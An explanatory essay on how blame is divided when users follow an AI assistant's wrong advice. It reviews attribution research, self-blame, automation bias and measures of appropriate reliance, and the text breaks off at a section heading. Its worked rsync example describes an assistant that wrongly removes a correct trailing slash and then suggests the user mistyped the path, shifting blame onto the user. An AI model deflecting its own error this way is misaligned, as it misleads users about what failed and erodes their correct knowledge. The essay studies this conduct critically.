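# Who gets blamed when people and AI assistants fail together, and how an assistant should signal its own fault

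## What blame means when a person and an assistant work together

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and gives instructions in ordinary language. People use assistants to repair computers, write code and set up software, and some of the instructions are wrong. When someone follows a wrong instruction and the job fails, the cause could be the advice, a slip by the person or a defect in the equipment. Psychologists call a person's explanation of what or who caused an outcome an attribution. Blame is the further judgement that someone is at fault for a bad outcome. People can attribute a failure to the wrong cause or blame the wrong party, and a user who takes the blame for an assistant's mistake may give up something they had right.

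Suppose a user wants to back up a folder of photographs with rsync, a command-line program for copying files. The user types `rsync -a photos/ /backup/photos`, which is correct. The assistant replies that the trailing slash after "photos" makes no difference, and removes it. The user runs the shortened command. The photographs arrive in `/backup/photos/photos`, one folder too deep, and the assistant asks whether the user mistyped the path.

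The slash matters because, according to the official rsync manual, a trailing slash on the source means "copy the contents of this directory". Without it, rsync copies the directory by name, which creates an extra level at the destination. The manual lists `rsync -av /src/foo /dest` and `rsync -av /src/foo/ /dest/foo` as equivalent commands, so a slash on the source goes with a full destination path. The assistant removed the slash but kept the full destination, which puts one photos folder inside another.

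It is an easy mistake to make. poc (2020), a contributor to a Fedora users' mailing list, called rsync's trailing-slash rule non-standard and specific to rsync, though someone else in the thread had noticed that the copy command on BSD and macOS treats the slash similarly.

### Cause, blame and liability

Courts test for factual causation by asking whether the harm would have happened but for a given act. By that test, nearly everyone involved caused the misplaced copy. The assistant deleted the slash, the user pressed Enter, and the developers of rsync chose an unusual convention. Because so many acts pass the test, passing it settles very little about who is to blame.

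*A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) treats blame as a distinct kind of moral judgement. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) set out the steps by which people reach it. An observer decides whether someone caused the event and whether they meant to. If they did not mean to, the observer asks whether they should have prevented it, and then whether they could have.

The user could have prevented the bad copy by keeping the slash, but it is hard to argue that they should have, since accepting corrections is most of the point of consulting an assistant. The assistant could have avoided the edit by checking the manual. People dispute whether software can have obligations, but we can ask instead whether the company that built the assistant should have prevented the edit, and the edit is still the faulty step. Rsync did what its manual describes, so it contributed to the bad copy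 without being at fault, unless one thinks its slash convention is a trap.

Onlookers may not be so careful. Three experiments in *Counterfactuals, Control, and Causation* found that people rate an actor with relevant knowledge as more of a cause than an ignorant actor who did the same thing. The knowledgeable actor brings to mind more ways things could have gone differently. If that carries over, the rsync user who knew the rule would look more responsible for losing the slash than a beginner who had never heard of it. Stedtler and Leventi (2025) also note in *Who is responsible* that people who know how something turned out overestimate how predictable it was. They link this hindsight bias to victim blaming.

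Liability is the legal question of who must pay and how much. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, use an example to show how much liability can differ from blame. A victim suffers $100,000 of harm, and a jury finds the victim 1% at fault. The same finding leads to different payments under different legal rules. Under comparative negligence, the victim recovers $99,000. Under contributory negligence, which bars recovery by any victim who shares the fault, the victim recovers nothing. Under joint and several liability, a defendant with 1% of the fault may have to pay the full $99,000 because the main culprit has less money.

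American tort law does not treat an AI system as a legal person, so it cannot be assigned a share of fault, be a defendant or compensate anyone. People blame it anyway. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 US participants to act as jurors in cases that included a loss of data, and to divide the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. About 36% of them gave the AI a share. The researchers then explained that the AI could not bear fault and asked for a new division. In 27% to 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation, blame shifted from the AI to the victim or the user. That range is too wide to establish the size of the effect, but it does show that blame an AI cannot bear does not automatically pass to the company that deployed it.

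### Three dimensions of an explanation

Nobody is going to sue over a nested folder. What matters there is the explanation the user settles on, because it shapes what the user does next. The standard account is the psychologist Bernard Weiner's attribution theory, which Maymon, Hall and colleagues (2018), in *Technology, attributions, and emotions in post-secondary education*, applied to computer trouble. The theory sorts causes by three properties:

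- **Locus:** whether the cause lies inside the person (an internal attribution) or outside (an external one).
- **Stability:** whether the cause is likely to last or to pass.
- **Controllability:** whether the person could change it.

A user who thinks "I mistyped the path" attributes the failure to an internal, temporary and controllable cause. "I have never understood the command line" is internal and stable, and feels beyond the user's control. "The assistant has the slash rule wrong" is external and probably stable, since the assistant may well repeat the claim. The user cannot correct the assistant's knowledge but can work around the error by reading the manual.

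Weiner's theory also connects these properties to emotions. People feel guilt over failures they think they controlled and shame over failures with internal causes they think they could not control. They feel hopeless when the cause looks permanent but can still hope when it looks temporary.

The assistant's question about a mistyped path wrongly implies that the next attempt will work, though it seems kind because it lets the user blame only a slip of the finger. *A Systematic Review of Teachers' Causal Attributions* explains that people expect a failure to recur when they attribute it to a stable cause, and a typing slip is not a stable cause. The user will therefore retype the command more carefully, still without the slash, and the photographs will go to the same wrong place. After a few attempts, the user will find it hard to believe that a slip was the cause and may conclude "I am bad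 at this" instead.

Maymon and colleagues studied how such explanations relate to emotions about computer problems in 559 university students, some on campus and some in online degree programmes. In one of their two studies, students named the cause of a computing problem they had once had, rated it on Weiner's dimensions, and then imagined a program crashing with an unsaved project in it. Stable attributions were associated with worse emotions in both studies. Locus showed no consistent pattern. External attributions were associated with more negative emotion in the imagined crash, but with more hope and less anxiety among online students facing minor problems in the other study. The stability result needs some caution because the items meant to measure it agreed poorly with one another (a reliability of .55 for campus students and .39 for online students, where .70 is a common minimum).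 These findings don't make an external explanation good or bad for the user in itself, and the explanation still has to be correct.

### Blaming the machine or believing it

Self-serving bias may lead users to blame the assistant when something goes wrong. This well-known bias is the tendency to take credit for good outcomes and blame bad ones on something outside oneself. Drivers, for example, blame accidents on the weather or other drivers and credit near misses to their own alertness. Shepperd, Malone and Sweeny (2008), in *Exploring Causes of the Self-serving Bias*, trace it partly to people's desire to think well of themselves and look good to others. It can also arise without vanity, because someone who expected to succeed through skill has little reason to suspect that skill first when things go wrong.

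That second mechanism limits the bias. Shepperd and colleagues report that the bias weakens, and may even reverse, when people expect to do badly. An administrator who runs rsync every night will probably suspect the assistant, but someone who pastes in commands nervously may not.

Studies with software have not found the bias reliably. Jia, Wu and Sundar (2022), in *Do We Blame it on the Machine*, sent 31 students on a treasure hunt with a phone app as their teammate, then randomly told them they had placed 1st or 68th out of 74. The ranking did not significantly affect how much students attributed the outcome to the app or to themselves, though the effect on attribution to themselves was close to significant (p = .06). With so few people and a single question for each attribution, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. *Are interface agents scapegoats* (2007), an experiment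 with 202 Microsoft Office users, also found that people do not always blame the software for failures, and that they blamed it more as its autonomy increased.

Other research suggests that users may avoid blaming the machine. Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can Computers Be Teammates?*, argued that people apply the social rules of human interaction to computers. For instance, people are polite to a computer that asks them to rate its performance. They behave this way even while denying that a computer deserves it, according to *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026). A user who treats the assistant as a colleague might hesitate to say it is wrong, and might take its question about the path in good faith.

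This has two difficulties. First, Jia and colleagues point out that the implications for attribution are unclear, and people do often blame colleagues. Second, the politeness effect may have faded. A direct replication, *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, did not find it. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that the effect should still hold for chatbots, which are newer and give stronger social cues, but that is an expectation, not a test of blame.

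People who believe that machines do not make mistakes can be expected to blame the user when the user and an assistant fail together. Researchers call this belief the perfect automation schema, and *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* describes it as common among people who have not yet watched a system at work. A similar belief, that the system's judgement is better than their own, leads people to follow bad advice. This is one source of automation bias, the over-reliance on automated output that *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses. The report cites an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort or if they already thought well of AI.

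A confident tone probably makes people more likely to blame themselves for an assistant's mistakes. Banks (2025) interviewed 28 people for *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, one of whom had asked a chatbot how to use jumper cables. The chatbot got the connections wrong and didn't say to start one of the cars, yet it "sounded really confident". This person caught the errors, but someone who trusted the chatbot more might have wondered what they had done wrong when the car didn't start.

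This kind of faith can also collapse. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that people who believe automation works either perfectly or not at all tend to lose trust more sharply after an error. But this happens only if the user sees the error as the machine's, and the assistant delays that recognition by asking about a typing mistake.

Both predictions depend on what the user expected of themselves and of the machine, so each can be true of different people. Self-blame is not rare. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found across four studies that people hold the human more responsible when the teammate is an AI, including when that human is themselves.

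### When blame and fault do not match

The table compares the party at fault with the party that gets blamed. "System" covers everything other than the user and the assistant, such as software, hardware and the network.

| At fault | People blame the assistant | People blame the user |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant:** removes a slash that mattered | Correct. The user restores the slash. | Wrong. The user gives up a correct rule, and the bad advice stands. |
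| **User:** types `/backup/photo` for `/backup/photos` | Wrong. The typing error stays, and the user discounts sound advice. | Correct. The user fixes the path. |
| **System:** a loose cable cuts off the backup disk | Wrong. The user throws out good instructions, and the cable stays loose. | Wrong. The user keeps retyping a correct command, and the cable stays loose. |

Real failures are often the fault of more than one party, and the table leaves those cases out. People also seem to overlook shared fault. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that users tend to blame a single party for a bad outcome, though not consistently the human or the AI.

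The rsync story belongs in the top right cell. An assistant shifts blame when it points to the user or the surroundings for a failure its own advice caused. If the user then loses confidence in something they had right, that is misplaced self-doubt. Some users blame human error unprompted. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, participants attributed a chatbot's factual error to human error, such as unclear input, in 11.79% of responses.

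The harm can outlast the failed copy. Suppose the user accepts that the path was the problem and shortens the destination to `/backup`. The command `rsync -a photos /backup` works, which seems to confirm two false beliefs, that the path was their mistake and that the slash is irrelevant. Months later they add `--delete`, which removes files from the destination if the source lacks them, and this time happen to include the slash. The command `rsync -a --delete photos/ /backup` copies the photographs directly into `/backup` and deletes every other backup stored there. *Why does one of there work and the other doesn't* (Howard, 2001) reproduces an older version of the manual, which includes the warning that the slash "becomes particularly important when using the --delete option".

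People would like an assistant that took the blame whenever there was doubt, but it would sometimes admit to errors it did not make and leave the real ones uncorrected. Stedtler and Leventi cite research in which people preferred robots that blamed themselves for mistakes over robots that blamed the person or the team. But if an assistant wrongly blames itself, a user who mistyped a path will keep using it, and a user with a loose cable won't check it.

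An assistant that falsely confesses to an error also loses trust it had earned. *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness* summarises research showing that a single error by an automated system lowers people's trust in it. Where expectations are high, trust falls further than it would after a human's error. A user who has just heard the assistant apologise for correct advice has reason to ignore the next piece of correct advice, perhaps a warning about `--delete`. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped* observes that blame among people has serious enough consequences that communities expect an accuser to produce evidence. An assistant should also need evidence to accuse itself.

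## Predicting whom users will blame

Designers who want an assistant to prevent misplaced blame need some idea of whom users will blame. Some researchers have given people instructions that failed and listened to them explain why. Others have asked people to imagine a mistake at a bank and divide the responsibility for it. The results conflict in places, and this seems to be partly because taking advice from an AI differs from sharing a job with one.

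### Following instructions that do not work

*Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (Khurana, Subramonyam and Chilana, 2024) describes a situation close to the rsync story. The researchers watched 16 people get help with Microsoft PowerPoint and Excel from assistants built on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. None of the participants had expertise in machine learning, but ten already knew ChatGPT, and seven often used PowerPoint and Excel.

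Each participant worked with two assistants, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4. One imitated ordinary ChatGPT. The researchers built the other, SoftAIBot, to look up relevant passages in the software's documentation before answering and to suggest better wordings for the user's question. Participants attempted two tasks with each assistant while thinking aloud, and gave an interview at the end. One task was to build an animated project timeline in PowerPoint, and another was to predict sales from income in Excel using linear regression.

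The experimenter compared the assistants' answers and the participants' work with correct steps that the team had worked out in advance.

| Task and assistant | Accuracy of the advice | Average share of the task completed |
|---|---|---|
| PowerPoint, ChatGPT | 37.5% | 35% |
| PowerPoint, SoftAIBot | 64.4% | 45% |
| Excel, ChatGPT | 45% | 40% |
| Excel, SoftAIBot | 65.7% | 55% |

Nobody finished any of the tasks. SoftAIBot's advice was significantly more accurate than ChatGPT's, but people did not complete significantly more of the work with it. The study had only 16 participants, so it could easily have missed a real benefit, and average completion was higher with SoftAIBot. People's opinion of the advice matters more for predicting blame. Eight of the 16 judged ChatGPT's help with PowerPoint accurate, although little more than a third of it was.

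One participant, P15, wanted a shape to travel down a slide and back up, almost in a zigzag. ChatGPT's instructions were to open the Animations tab, choose "More Motion Paths" and select the zigzag option. According to Khurana and colleagues, the software had no such option. P15 searched for it without success and wondered why finding it was left to the user. P15's trust was not shaken, however, and P15 told the researchers, "I [will] doubt myself before doubting AI."

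P15 was not unusual. Ten of the 16 participants could not match wrong instructions to the real menus, and only three recognised that the assistant could be wrong. One of those three compared it with Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, where an answer is visibly one person's opinion and readers have ways to check it. With an LLM, this participant had to follow the steps to find out whether they worked.

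Six participants suspected instead that the assistant had not accounted for their version of the software. This is a reasonable guess, because menus change between versions, and a menu item from another version looks the same to the user as an invented one.

People did not always side with the assistant. They found ChatGPT's instructions vaguer than SoftAIBot's, and nine began to doubt ChatGPT's credibility. Fourteen assumed that SoftAIBot was correct because its answers were well formatted. They seem to have judged the advice by its appearance because they had little other evidence. If so, users are less likely to blame an assistant that presents its steps in a neat list, even when the steps are wrong.

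Khurana and colleagues heard participants blame themselves in remarks and interviews, but they did not measure self-blame or count how many people expressed it. Some of it may have been correct, because participants also struggled to find menu options that did exist. One said that the step might be right and that they couldn't apply it because they did not use Excel regularly, which could well have been true. Another, P05, could not tell whether the question, the system or the suggested solution was at fault. The study had no group that received the same bad instructions from a person or a manual, so although it shows that people blame themselves for an assistant's errors, it can't show that they do so more because the adviser is an AI.

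GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the accuracy figures are a poor guide to current assistants. Users could well react the same way today when a confident instruction fails, and failures are still common. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), participants reported a failure in 30.0% of conversations with follow-up prompts, against 12.0% of those with a single exchange. Conversations about coding and debugging needed follow-ups most often, 80.0% of the time. One failed conversation looked productive and the user gave it a good rating. The failure showed up only in the user's separate note on the outcome, so an assistant cannot count on users to tell it about its mistakes.

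Better models might make users more likely to blame themselves for each remaining error, because someone whose assistant has been right a hundred times has good reason to suspect themselves first when something goes wrong. Warnings may not help much. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) cites earlier research in which people assumed that LLM-generated code was correct even after a warning that it might contain bugs.

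Experienced users probably react differently. *Emotional Strain and Frustration in LLM Interactions in Software Engineering* (2025) surveyed 62 people about how an LLM's failure to help affected their motivation. For 48 of them, motivation did not change because they treated the LLM as a non-critical tool and carried on with the task. Thirteen lost motivation. The survey did not ask about blame, but people who expect occasional failures and know another way to do the job have less reason to take a failure personally.

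### How self-blame keeps bad advice in use

Self-blame can do further harm by making users less careful with the next piece of advice, as Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*. In their experiment, 100 people who knew the rules of chess each tried to solve 30 puzzles with an AI's help.

In the experiment described in *Data on human decision, feedback, and confidence* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), players chose a move for each chess puzzle, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final move, which could be either of the two or something else. After reading a message saying whether the final move was advantageous or disadvantageous, they rated, on two five-point scales, how good they were at making good chess moves and how good the AI was.

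The researchers controlled the quality of the advice with Stockfish, a chess program that ranks the possible moves. A good suggestion was the top-ranked move, and a bad one was the seventh-ranked, chosen so that it always put the player at a disadvantage. Half of the players got good suggestions 80% of the time for the first 20 puzzles and 20% of the time for the last 10. For the other half, the 20% rate came first.

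Players gained five points for an advantageous move and lost five for a disadvantageous one. A player who accepted everything the poor AI suggested would lose three points per puzzle on average (0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 5 = −3). A cash prize for scoring above 40 gave players a reason to avoid such losses.

Poor advice lowered the players' confidence in themselves. That confidence, rather than their confidence in the AI, determined whether they accepted suggestions. Chong and colleagues concluded that people often wrongly blame themselves and enter a "vicious cycle" of relying on a bad AI. The cycle can run like this:

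1. The player picks a good move, the AI suggests a bad one, and the player switches to it.
2. The player learns that the final move was disadvantageous.
3. The player takes this as evidence of being bad at chess, and their self-confidence falls.
4. With less faith in their own judgement, the player is more likely to accept the next suggestion, which is probably bad too.

The feedback in this experiment makes the cycle easier to fall into. The program recorded whether the player's first move was good, but players never saw this. Someone who gave up a good move for a bad one learned only that the bad one had failed. Similarly, the misplaced photographs give the rsync user evidence against the command they ran, but the user learns nothing about the correct command they typed first and never ran.

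Some of the lost confidence was justified. The player always chose the final move, and a player who cannot recognise a bad suggestion has learned something true about their chess. But it is a mistake to conclude that the AI must be the better judge, since it was right only one time in five in the poor phase.

The cycle may not appear in every task. Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers' dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate* describes the chess study and a study of people designing trusses, the frameworks of bars that hold up bridges and roofs. In the truss study, designers lost confidence in the AI when it performed poorly. At first, their self-confidence did not depend on the AI's accuracy, but it fell when that accuracy changed, even when it improved.

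Confidence in the AI also made the designers more likely to accept its suggestions, whereas self-confidence made them less likely to. This gives people a way out of the cycle, because a designer who notices that the AI is poor can stop following its suggestions. In the chess study, doubts about the AI did not have this effect.

A user's opinion of themselves is therefore worth tracking as well as their opinion of the assistant. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reviews studies showing that people weigh their confidence in themselves against their confidence in an aid when they decide whether to use reminders or notes. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that a person's self-confidence can also shift towards the confidence that an AI expresses.

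### Sharing responsibility with an AI teammate

Unlike the PowerPoint and chess studies, Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI with a human helper, in four experiments. The 1,801 participants in total read about a two-member team that checks loan applications at a bank. One member was a human, and the other was either an AI system or a second human. Participants then learned that an audit had found the team responsible for a mistake, but nothing in the story showed which member had made it. They used a slider to divide the responsibility between the two members.

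Some participants imagined being the human in the team, while others judged that human as onlookers. The scores below are the average share of responsibility, out of 100, that participants gave that human. In the human-only teams, the scores are for the participant or, when an onlooker judged, for the first employee.

| Experiment | Who judges | The mistake | Beside an AI | Beside a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
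| 1 (302 people) | The team member | Discrimination against loan clients | 47.81 | 40.81 |
| 2 (602 people) | An onlooker | Falsified financial information | about 65 | 51.42 |
| 2 | An onlooker | Wrong file numbers | 64.96 | 53.83 |
| 3 (296 people) | The team member | Loans that clients could not afford | 58.85 | 48.49 |
| 4 (601 people) | The team member | Discrimination against loan clients | 55.64 | 45.30 |
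| 4 | An onlooker | Discrimination against loan clients | 64.10 | 55.08 |

People assigned the human more responsibility beside an AI than beside another human in all six comparisons, but this does not mean they always assigned the human more than the AI. The first experiment is easy to misread here because the paper's main text describes a slider running from "I am not responsible" to "I am responsible". A score of 47.81 on such a slider would not show how responsible people thought the AI was.

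The questionnaire in the paper's appendix has "You" at one end of the slider and the AI or the colleague at the other. The researchers reversed half of the answers so that a higher number always meant more responsibility for the participant. On this scale 50 is an even split, so a score of 47.81 leaves 52.19 for the AI. If half of the 302 participants were in the AI group, the standard error of that average is about 2.7 points, so it is statistically indistinguishable from 50. People in the first experiment therefore took about as much responsibility as they gave the AI, and more than they would have taken beside a colleague. In the other five comparisons, the human's share was above half.

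A designer who knows the average still can't predict much about an individual user, because people's answers varied widely. In the first experiment, the standard deviation was 33.18 points for people working with an AI and 23.56 for those working with a human, and answers also varied more in the later AI groups. Some people evidently put most of the responsibility on the AI, while others took most of it themselves.

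#### Participants and onlookers

People teamed with an AI still blamed themselves less than onlookers blamed someone in the same position, as the self-serving bias predicts. In the fourth experiment, participants who imagined working with an AI gave themselves 55.64, while onlookers gave 64.10 to an employee called Jo in the same position. The gap was similar in human-only teams (45.30 against 55.08).

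People rated their own responsibility for a failure 8 to 10 points lower than onlookers rated someone else's, and having an AI teammate instead of a human raised the rating by 9 to 10 points. The two effects nearly cancel out, so people working with an AI judged themselves (55.64) about as harshly as onlookers judged someone working with a human (55.08). Nyilasy and colleagues describe the AI effect as strong enough to counteract people's tendency to blame themselves less, but it may be more accurate to say that the two effects add together.

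The severity of the mistake made no significant difference. Onlookers were about as ready to hold the human responsible for wrong file numbers, which made another team work some overtime, as for falsified client records that led to financial hardship. Outside banking, some of the people Banks interviewed about misbehaving AI systems also faulted the user for not walking away or trying another model.

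#### Why the human's share goes up

Nyilasy and colleagues argue that people see an AI as having little autonomy because it works within limits set by others, so the human appears to be the one with real choices. In the second experiment, onlookers rated the human's share of the team's autonomy at about 70 out of 100 when the teammate was an AI and 53 when it was another human. In the researchers' statistical model, this difference accounts for 5.33 of the 12.15 points that having an AI teammate added to the human's responsibility.

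They also tested two rival explanations, and the results supported neither. The first was that people take responsibility because working with an AI threatens their sense of worth, but participants who worked with an AI reported no significantly greater threat. The second was that people excuse the AI because it seems to have less of a mind. Participants did rate it lower on abilities such as telling right from wrong and making plans, but these ratings did not predict how they divided the responsibility.

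The evidence that perceived autonomy affects how people assign responsibility is still incomplete. The researchers measured perceived autonomy but did not vary it, and they asked about it after participants had divided the responsibility. Participants who had just held the human responsible may have described the human as free to choose in order to be consistent.

The questions may explain another part of the effect. Experiments 2 to 4 averaged three sliders, one of which asked who should take most of the punishment. It is hard to see how anyone would punish an AI system, so participants could move that slider towards the human without thinking that the human did anything worse. Experiment 1 used a single slider that did not mention punishment, and its effect was the smallest, at 7 points against 9 to 14 in the others. Experiment 4 used the same discrimination story as Experiment 1 but with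 the three sliders, and people alongside an AI gave themselves almost 8 points more than in Experiment 1. Different people took part, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Nyilasy and colleagues consider an even split of blame rational because the story gives no reason to blame either side. That is debatable, since a bank employee has duties to customers that an AI system does not have, and part of the job may be to catch the system's errors. If participants assumed this, they gave the human more than half the blame because of what the job involves, which need not be a bias.

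The experiments used imagined scenarios set in one kind of workplace, so nobody processed a real loan or suffered for a mistake. The researchers did not publish their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data (preregistration), though they have since released the data and code. The first result was only just significant (p = .036), but the effect went in the same direction every time and the later results were much clearer, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

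### When people blame the machine

In *Following wrong suggestions*, however, Beretta, Zancanaro and Lepri (2019) presented people with two scenarios in which they followed a suggestion that turned out badly, one from a human expert and the other from an intelligent machine. People felt significantly less responsible for the wrong choice when the machine had made the suggestion.

The AI had a different role in the lending experiments, so the results don't necessarily conflict. The lending team had a joint duty, and someone had to answer for its mistake, whereas Beretta's participants took advice. Having taken advice from a machine may be a better excuse than having taken it from an expert, or people may feel freer to fault a machine than an expert who was trying to help. Since people have been found to be polite to computers, the second explanation requires them to be less polite to computers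 than to humans, which seems likely enough.

An rsync user is taking advice, so the older experiment is the better guide here, but it is still a weak basis for prediction. Its participants imagined the failure, and they did so years before people were used to chatbots that explain themselves fluently and answer follow-up questions. Beretta and colleagues did not find that self-blame disappears, and they suggested further research on how machines could give advice in ways that help users cope with it.

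The treasure hunt with a phone app did not settle whether people tend to blame machines. People who have confided in a computer may be slower to blame it. Youngme Moon's *Don't Blame the Computer* (2003), cited in *Why We Need to Destroy the Illusion of Speaking to A Human* (2026), is about how such self-disclosure moderates the self-serving bias. Chatbot users often reveal a lot about themselves while explaining a problem, so this is worth testing with current assistants.

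The two sides come closest to agreeing on autonomy. In the 2007 experiment with Microsoft Office users, people blamed the software more when it acted more on its own. The lending experiments similarly suggest that people blame an AI less when they think it has little freedom to act. If both are right, users will blame an AI agent that runs the rsync command itself more than an assistant that only tells them what to type.

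That prediction needs its own test. A user who gives an agent permission to run commands may feel, or hear from others, that giving permission was the mistake. Nyilasy and colleagues propose varying how much initiative an AI has and whether a human must approve its actions. An approval button could make users much more likely to blame themselves, because it leaves them formally in charge of commands they may not understand.

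### Blaming the wrong AI

People increasingly work with several AI systems at once, so they can correctly attribute a failure to an AI but blame the wrong one. The experiment in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* used a naval battle game to put people in this situation.

The player commanded five aircraft and had two AI advisers. One recommended how many aircraft should defend the player's carrier, and the other how many should attack the enemy's. Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes, with 30 seconds for each, and saw their final score at the end. Each played six games. The analysis covers 26 of the 30 participants.

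The best results came from launching the defending aircraft late and a few at a time, which is not what the defence adviser recommended. The timing of the attack mattered less. Yet after a bad game, players who kept the defence that had lost them points often changed their attack from early to late. They were more likely to leave the timing of the attack alone after a good game.

The researchers interpret this as players blaming the wrong adviser. One plausible reason, they suggest, is that players felt they had lost because they lacked defence, so they kept aircraft back without reconsidering how they used the defenders they already had. The cause was hard to work out because the score arrived only after a series of decisions based on advice from both AIs.

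However, the players' thoughts are inferred from their moves. A player might have delayed the attack out of caution, without blaming the attack adviser. The questionnaires asked about each adviser's mistakes, but the researchers have not analysed those answers. The "best" strategy is the one that scored highest in these games, and nobody has proved that it is optimal.

Something similar could happen in ordinary troubleshooting. Suppose one assistant writes a backup script, a second schedules it, and a week later the user finds the backup in the wrong place. Because the failure appeared when the scheduled job ran, the user may edit the schedule and leave the faulty script alone. The user needs to know which step failed, so blaming AI in general would not help.

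### Conditions that move blame

The table grades the evidence for each condition. "Moderate" means a clear result from a sizeable experiment or from several that agree, but it is unclear how far the result applies to technical help. "Weak" means a small study, a single imagined scenario or an inference from behaviour. "Indirect" means research on other situations. No condition is rated "strong", which would require repeated experiments in which people followed an assistant's instructions on real equipment and then explained what went wrong.

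| Condition | Who gets more of the blame | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI is a teammate and the cause is unclear | The human, compared with having a human teammate | Four imagined lending scenarios from Nyilasy and colleagues, 1,801 people | Moderate |
| An onlooker judges the failure | The human, compared with how people judge themselves | One of those experiments, 601 people | Moderate |
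| The AI gives a run of bad advice, and the person learns only how the final choice turned out | The user | 100 chess players studied by Chong and colleagues; truss designers reacted differently | Moderate for chess, weak elsewhere |
| The steps look neat and the user barely knows the software | The user | Remarks and interviews from the 16 people whom Khurana and colleagues observed | Weak |
| The user expected to do badly | The user | General research on the self-serving bias by Shepperd and colleagues | Indirect |
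| The software acts more on its own | The AI | 202 Office users; autonomy ratings in one lending experiment | Moderate |
| The advice comes from a machine and not from a human expert | The AI, in that people feel less responsible themselves | Imagined scenarios from Beretta and colleagues | Weak |
| The instructions are vague | The AI | Nine of the 16 people in the PowerPoint and Excel study | Weak |
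| Several AIs advise and the result comes late | Possibly the wrong AI | The moves of 26 players in a naval game | Weak |

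## Finding out whether wrong advice has displaced correct knowledge

Users who blame themselves for an assistant's mistake may still know what they knew before. Suppose two people know that the trailing slash matters in rsync, and the assistant tells them it doesn't. One still thinks it matters but is no longer sure, which is misplaced self-doubt. The other believes the assistant and is now more certain of the wrong answer than they were of the right one.

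The person who dropped the rule is harder to help because they still feel confident. They have no reason to open the manual, and if a researcher asked whether the assistant had made them less sure, they would honestly say no. To detect both kinds of harm, researchers need to know what people believed before and after the advice, and how sure they were each time. Some studies record only part of this, which limits what they can show.

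### Right answers kept and wrong answers corrected

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose two measures that compare a person's answers before and after seeing the AI's advice. Relative self-reliance is the share of final answers that are right when the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. Relative AI reliance is the share that are right when the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.

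Cases where the person and the AI agree from the start count towards neither measure. If someone's answer matches the AI's and never changes, nobody can tell whether they relied on the AI or on themselves.

Suppose users and an assistant disagree on 100 troubleshooting questions, each with two possible answers. The users are right on 40 and keep 26 of those answers, so relative self-reliance is 26/40 = 0.65. The assistant is right on the other 60, and the users accept 45 of its corrections, so relative AI reliance is 45/60 = 0.75. The users start with 40 right answers and finish with 26 + 45 = 71. A team that tracks only accuracy would see this improvement but miss that the assistant's wrong advice led users to abandon 14 right answers.

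Very different assistants can produce the same total:

| Assistant | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected | Relative self-reliance | Relative AI reliance | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the example above) | 26 of 40 | 45 of 60 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 71 |
| B | 40 of 40 | 31 of 60 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 71 |
| C | 11 of 40 | 60 of 60 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 71 |

Users abandon 29 correct answers because of assistant C's advice and none because of assistant B's. Relative self-reliance is not enough by itself, because a user who ignores all advice scores a perfect 1 on it and 0 on relative AI reliance. Estimates from small samples are also imprecise. With 40 cases, the 95% confidence interval around 0.65 runs from about 0.50 to 0.80.

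Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment shows that accuracy can stay almost the same even when advice changes many answers. They asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Among those who got the AI's verdict without an explanation, relative self-reliance was 71.87% and relative AI reliance was 29.59%, but accuracy only went from 55.50% before the advice to 53.94% after it. The researchers had picked reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half of them. If people's first answers were equally accurate on the reviews the AI got right and those it got wrong, the advice led them to change about 8 right answers per 100 reviews to wrong ones, and about 7 wrong answers to right ones.

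A second group also saw which words had influenced the AI's verdict. This raised relative AI reliance to 38.87% but did not significantly change relative self-reliance. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples made people better at accepting right advice than explanations without them, but relative self-reliance was 1.0% to 24.6% lower than with no explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that people overrode wrong advice about equally often with an explanation (37.7%) and without one (40.0%). An assistant that explains itself more persuasively may therefore help users who were wrong without protecting those who were right.

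Figures from different papers are hard to compare because researchers use similar names for different quantities. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) defines over-reliance as the share of wrong advice that ends in a wrong final answer, even if the person was wrong from the start. Suppose assistant A also gives wrong advice in 30 cases where the user already had the same wrong answer and keeps it. Over-reliance is then (14 + 30)/70, or 63%, although the advice displaced a right answer in only 14 of the 70 cases. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that researchers still haven't agreed on a set of measures.

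Relative self-reliance also doesn't measure self-doubt. A user who keeps the right answer but goes from 95% sure to 55% sure counts as a complete success, so researchers have to measure confidence separately to find that harm.

### Confidence that drifts towards the AI's

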